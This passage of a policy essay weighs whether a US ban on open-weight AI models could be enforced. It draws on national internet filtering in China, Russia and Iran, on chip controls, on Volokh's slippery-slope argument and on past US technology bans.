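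Most of these companies have money at stake, and so does Anthropic, which competes with the makers of open models. Lambert, whose newsletter also signed the industry letter, accuses Anthropic of trying to use regulation to protect its business. But Amodei also thinks an American ban on Chinese models would miss the dangerous users, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

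MacCarthy, Amodei and Lambert all oppose banning open models as a category, but they disagree about what to do with a particular model that fails a safety test. Banning a handful of such models would do much less economic harm than the ban the start-ups feared.

Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare signed Nvidia's letter, and they are the kinds of company MacCarthy expects to carry out a ban. Comcast, a large American internet provider, also signed. These companies would presumably obey a clear law, but they would lobby and sue to keep it narrow.

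### Whom the ban has to stop

National filters have affected typical users much more than determined ones. Many Beijing students ignored the free circumvention tool that researchers gave them. Iranians with money or skill still got online during the 88-day shutdown, though over bad connections.

An American ban could keep businesses away from a model without filtering the network, because a company that defied it would risk fines, lawsuits and lost contracts. This works better in a country with reliable courts, where companies expect to be sued.

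If the ban has to stop a few dangerous people, the evidence from China, Russia and Iran counts against relying on a firewall. Such a person needs only one successful download, and even Iran could not keep everyone offline. Investigators would probably find these people through informants, purchases of dangerous materials or evidence from other crimes.

A filter would therefore make the most difference to people between these groups, such as students and hobbyists who have little reason to fear a lawsuit and might not bother with a VPN. Arguments for a ban are usually about terrorists, hackers or businesses that depend on China. Keeping hobbyists from downloading weights might slow the spread of copies a little, but it is a weak reason to inspect a whole country's internet traffic.

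The Chinese evidence may also overstate how easily people give up. The students had grown up without the foreign news sites they ignored, whereas many American programmers already use open models. An abrupt ban could send some of them to VPNs, as the 2014 Instagram block did in China. How many would depend on whether they had good lawful models to switch to.

### Whether other countries cooperate

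States often filter their own networks because foreign companies refuse to do what they ask. Russia slowed Twitter for failing to comply with censorship rules, and China blocked Hugging Face, which it could not supervise. The same reasoning applies under any political system. If foreign developers and hosts stopped publishing a model, the United States would have little left to block, but if they refused, a strict ban would push the country towards filtering.

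China matters most because its laboratories make practically all of the up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Reuters reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models, perhaps only future ones, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Transpacifica notes that withdrawing weights after release would have no practical effect. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads a later proposal for export controls as Beijing showing that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

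Dawn quotes Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor, who expects that if officials see models at the level of Mythos as risky, China "will also not want them to be open". Mythos is a powerful model that Anthropic has not released to the public. But observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown on open weights since January 2025, and Webster pointed out in August 2026 that open-weight releases had continued.

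If China restricted model weights to preserve a commercial lead, it might keep a model from foreigners but let domestic companies use it widely, and the file could then leak. It would have more reason to secure the file if it shared other countries' fear of biological attacks.

Two cooperating governments might not be enough for long. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo any system built on a few suppliers. Plan A tries to bring in other countries by giving them a share of the available computing power, so they would have something to lose by leaving.

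### Whether the model needs scarce hardware

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to the uranium used in nuclear weapons. They want governments to know where the most powerful chips are and stop smugglers from supplying them to terrorists. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that chip controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while open-weight models and widely available paid services are only months behind the best systems.

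Who is right depends on the size of the model. A government could control training at the largest scale for some time. Alexander says that the biggest successful training run across scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and even that run used AI chips. Running a very large model also takes an expensive server. But a small model runs on an ordinary computer, so if one were dangerous enough to ban, a government could not stop its use by controlling chips.

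VPN bans in China, Russia and Iran offer little evidence on this question, since anyone with a phone can use a VPN. The closest case may be Starlink in Iran, which needs a terminal that neighbours can see and police can confiscate. Many people there wanted a terminal but were afraid to own one. They feared a government that punishes people harshly, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how Americans would react. The case does suggest that a ban is easier to enforce when people need a physical object that is hard to hide.

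Hardware controls weaken as hardware improves. Alexander estimates that the price of AI computing power falls about 30% a year, so computing power that costs $300,000 today would cost about $50,000 in five years. But memory limits who can run a model like Kimi K3, and memory prices rose sharply in 2026.

A government can also change its mind about chip controls. When the Trump administration dropped the rule on exporting closed model weights in May 2025, it said it was strengthening its chip controls, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong. That December it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds.

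### Whether a government would accept leakage

The law professor Eugene Volokh describes how a mild ban can create support for a harsh one in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022). Some people would rather have no ban, but once there is a law they dislike seeing others ignore it. Volokh's example was marijuana, but a mild weight ban could cover only companies, and a harsh one could add filtering and limits on VPNs. Suppose that any change needs 55% of the vote. In his invented example, the votes would go like this:

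| Proposed change | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From no ban to a harsh ban | 50% | Fails |
| From no ban to a mild ban | 60% | Passes |
| From a mild ban to a harsh ban | 60% | Passes |
| From a harsh ban to no ban | 50% | Fails |

The country ends up with a harsh ban it would have rejected at the start, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The swing voters are the fifth of the public who like no ban best and an ignored ban least, so they back a harsh ban once the only alternative is an ignored one.

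Volokh lists several pressures toward tougher enforcement. Politicians don't like to admit that a law has failed. Law-abiding people also stop once something is banned, and the remaining offenders look less sympathetic. This is a problem for MacCarthy. If outlawed models survived only on the criminal fringe, as he hopes, voters might support tougher enforcement against their users. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh describes another mechanism, in which an early step makes a later one cheaper. One example is the British court order that had BT reuse its Cleanfeed equipment against a piracy site.

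Russia tightened its controls after each round of evasion, but it was also at war, had blocked platforms that millions of people used every day, and had no independent court to stop it. Its example can show what the later steps look like, but it is weak evidence that a democracy would take them.

American governments have often backed away from technology restrictions instead of tightening them. The federal ban on TikTok took effect for one weekend and then went unenforced for a year, according to PolisPandit's *Banning What Beats Us*. In the 1990s the government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan write that court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid these restrictions. Encryption then became essential to online shopping and banking.

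Governments sometimes leave a leaky ban in place without tightening it. Britain tolerated leaks in its filter against child abuse images, but its age checks led to a debate about VPNs within months. A ban on a few models that had failed safety tests would probably be more like the filter. A ban on every Chinese open model would affect far more people and businesses, so evasion would be more common and more visible. Their opposition could also make the government give up, as happened with the US ban on TikTok.

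A terrorist attack carried out with a banned model would be a harder test than any of these. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. But Kapoor and Narayanan also note that terrorism with dynamite, then a new technology, helped to expand the FBI's surveillance. Fear of terrorism has led to both a narrow law and wider surveillance in the United States, and nobody can say with much confidence which would follow an attack that involved AI.

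The US government would need more than the power to punish companies for hosting banned files if it wanted a national filter. It would probably need a new law, which internet providers, VPN companies and users would challenge in court. Courts would make a firewall less likely, but they might still allow small extensions of existing filtering equipment. Enforcing the ban only against model hubs and cloud companies would avoid installing that equipment.

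One commenter on the LessWrong critique of Plan A makes a more general objection. He argues that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that gives the people in charge more power, and that they will prefer the second plan. One of Plan A's authors replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator. The reply is fair, but the risk remains, and critics of a weight ban can reasonably ask for safeguards in the law itself.

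Volokh suggests pairing a mild measure with assurances that the government will reject a harsher one. A ban on weights could, for example, forbid officials from enforcing it by ordering internet providers to block sites or VPNs. A minister's promise would be weaker, because the British government was exploring credit card checks on VPN users four months after promising not to ban VPNs or set an age limit for them.
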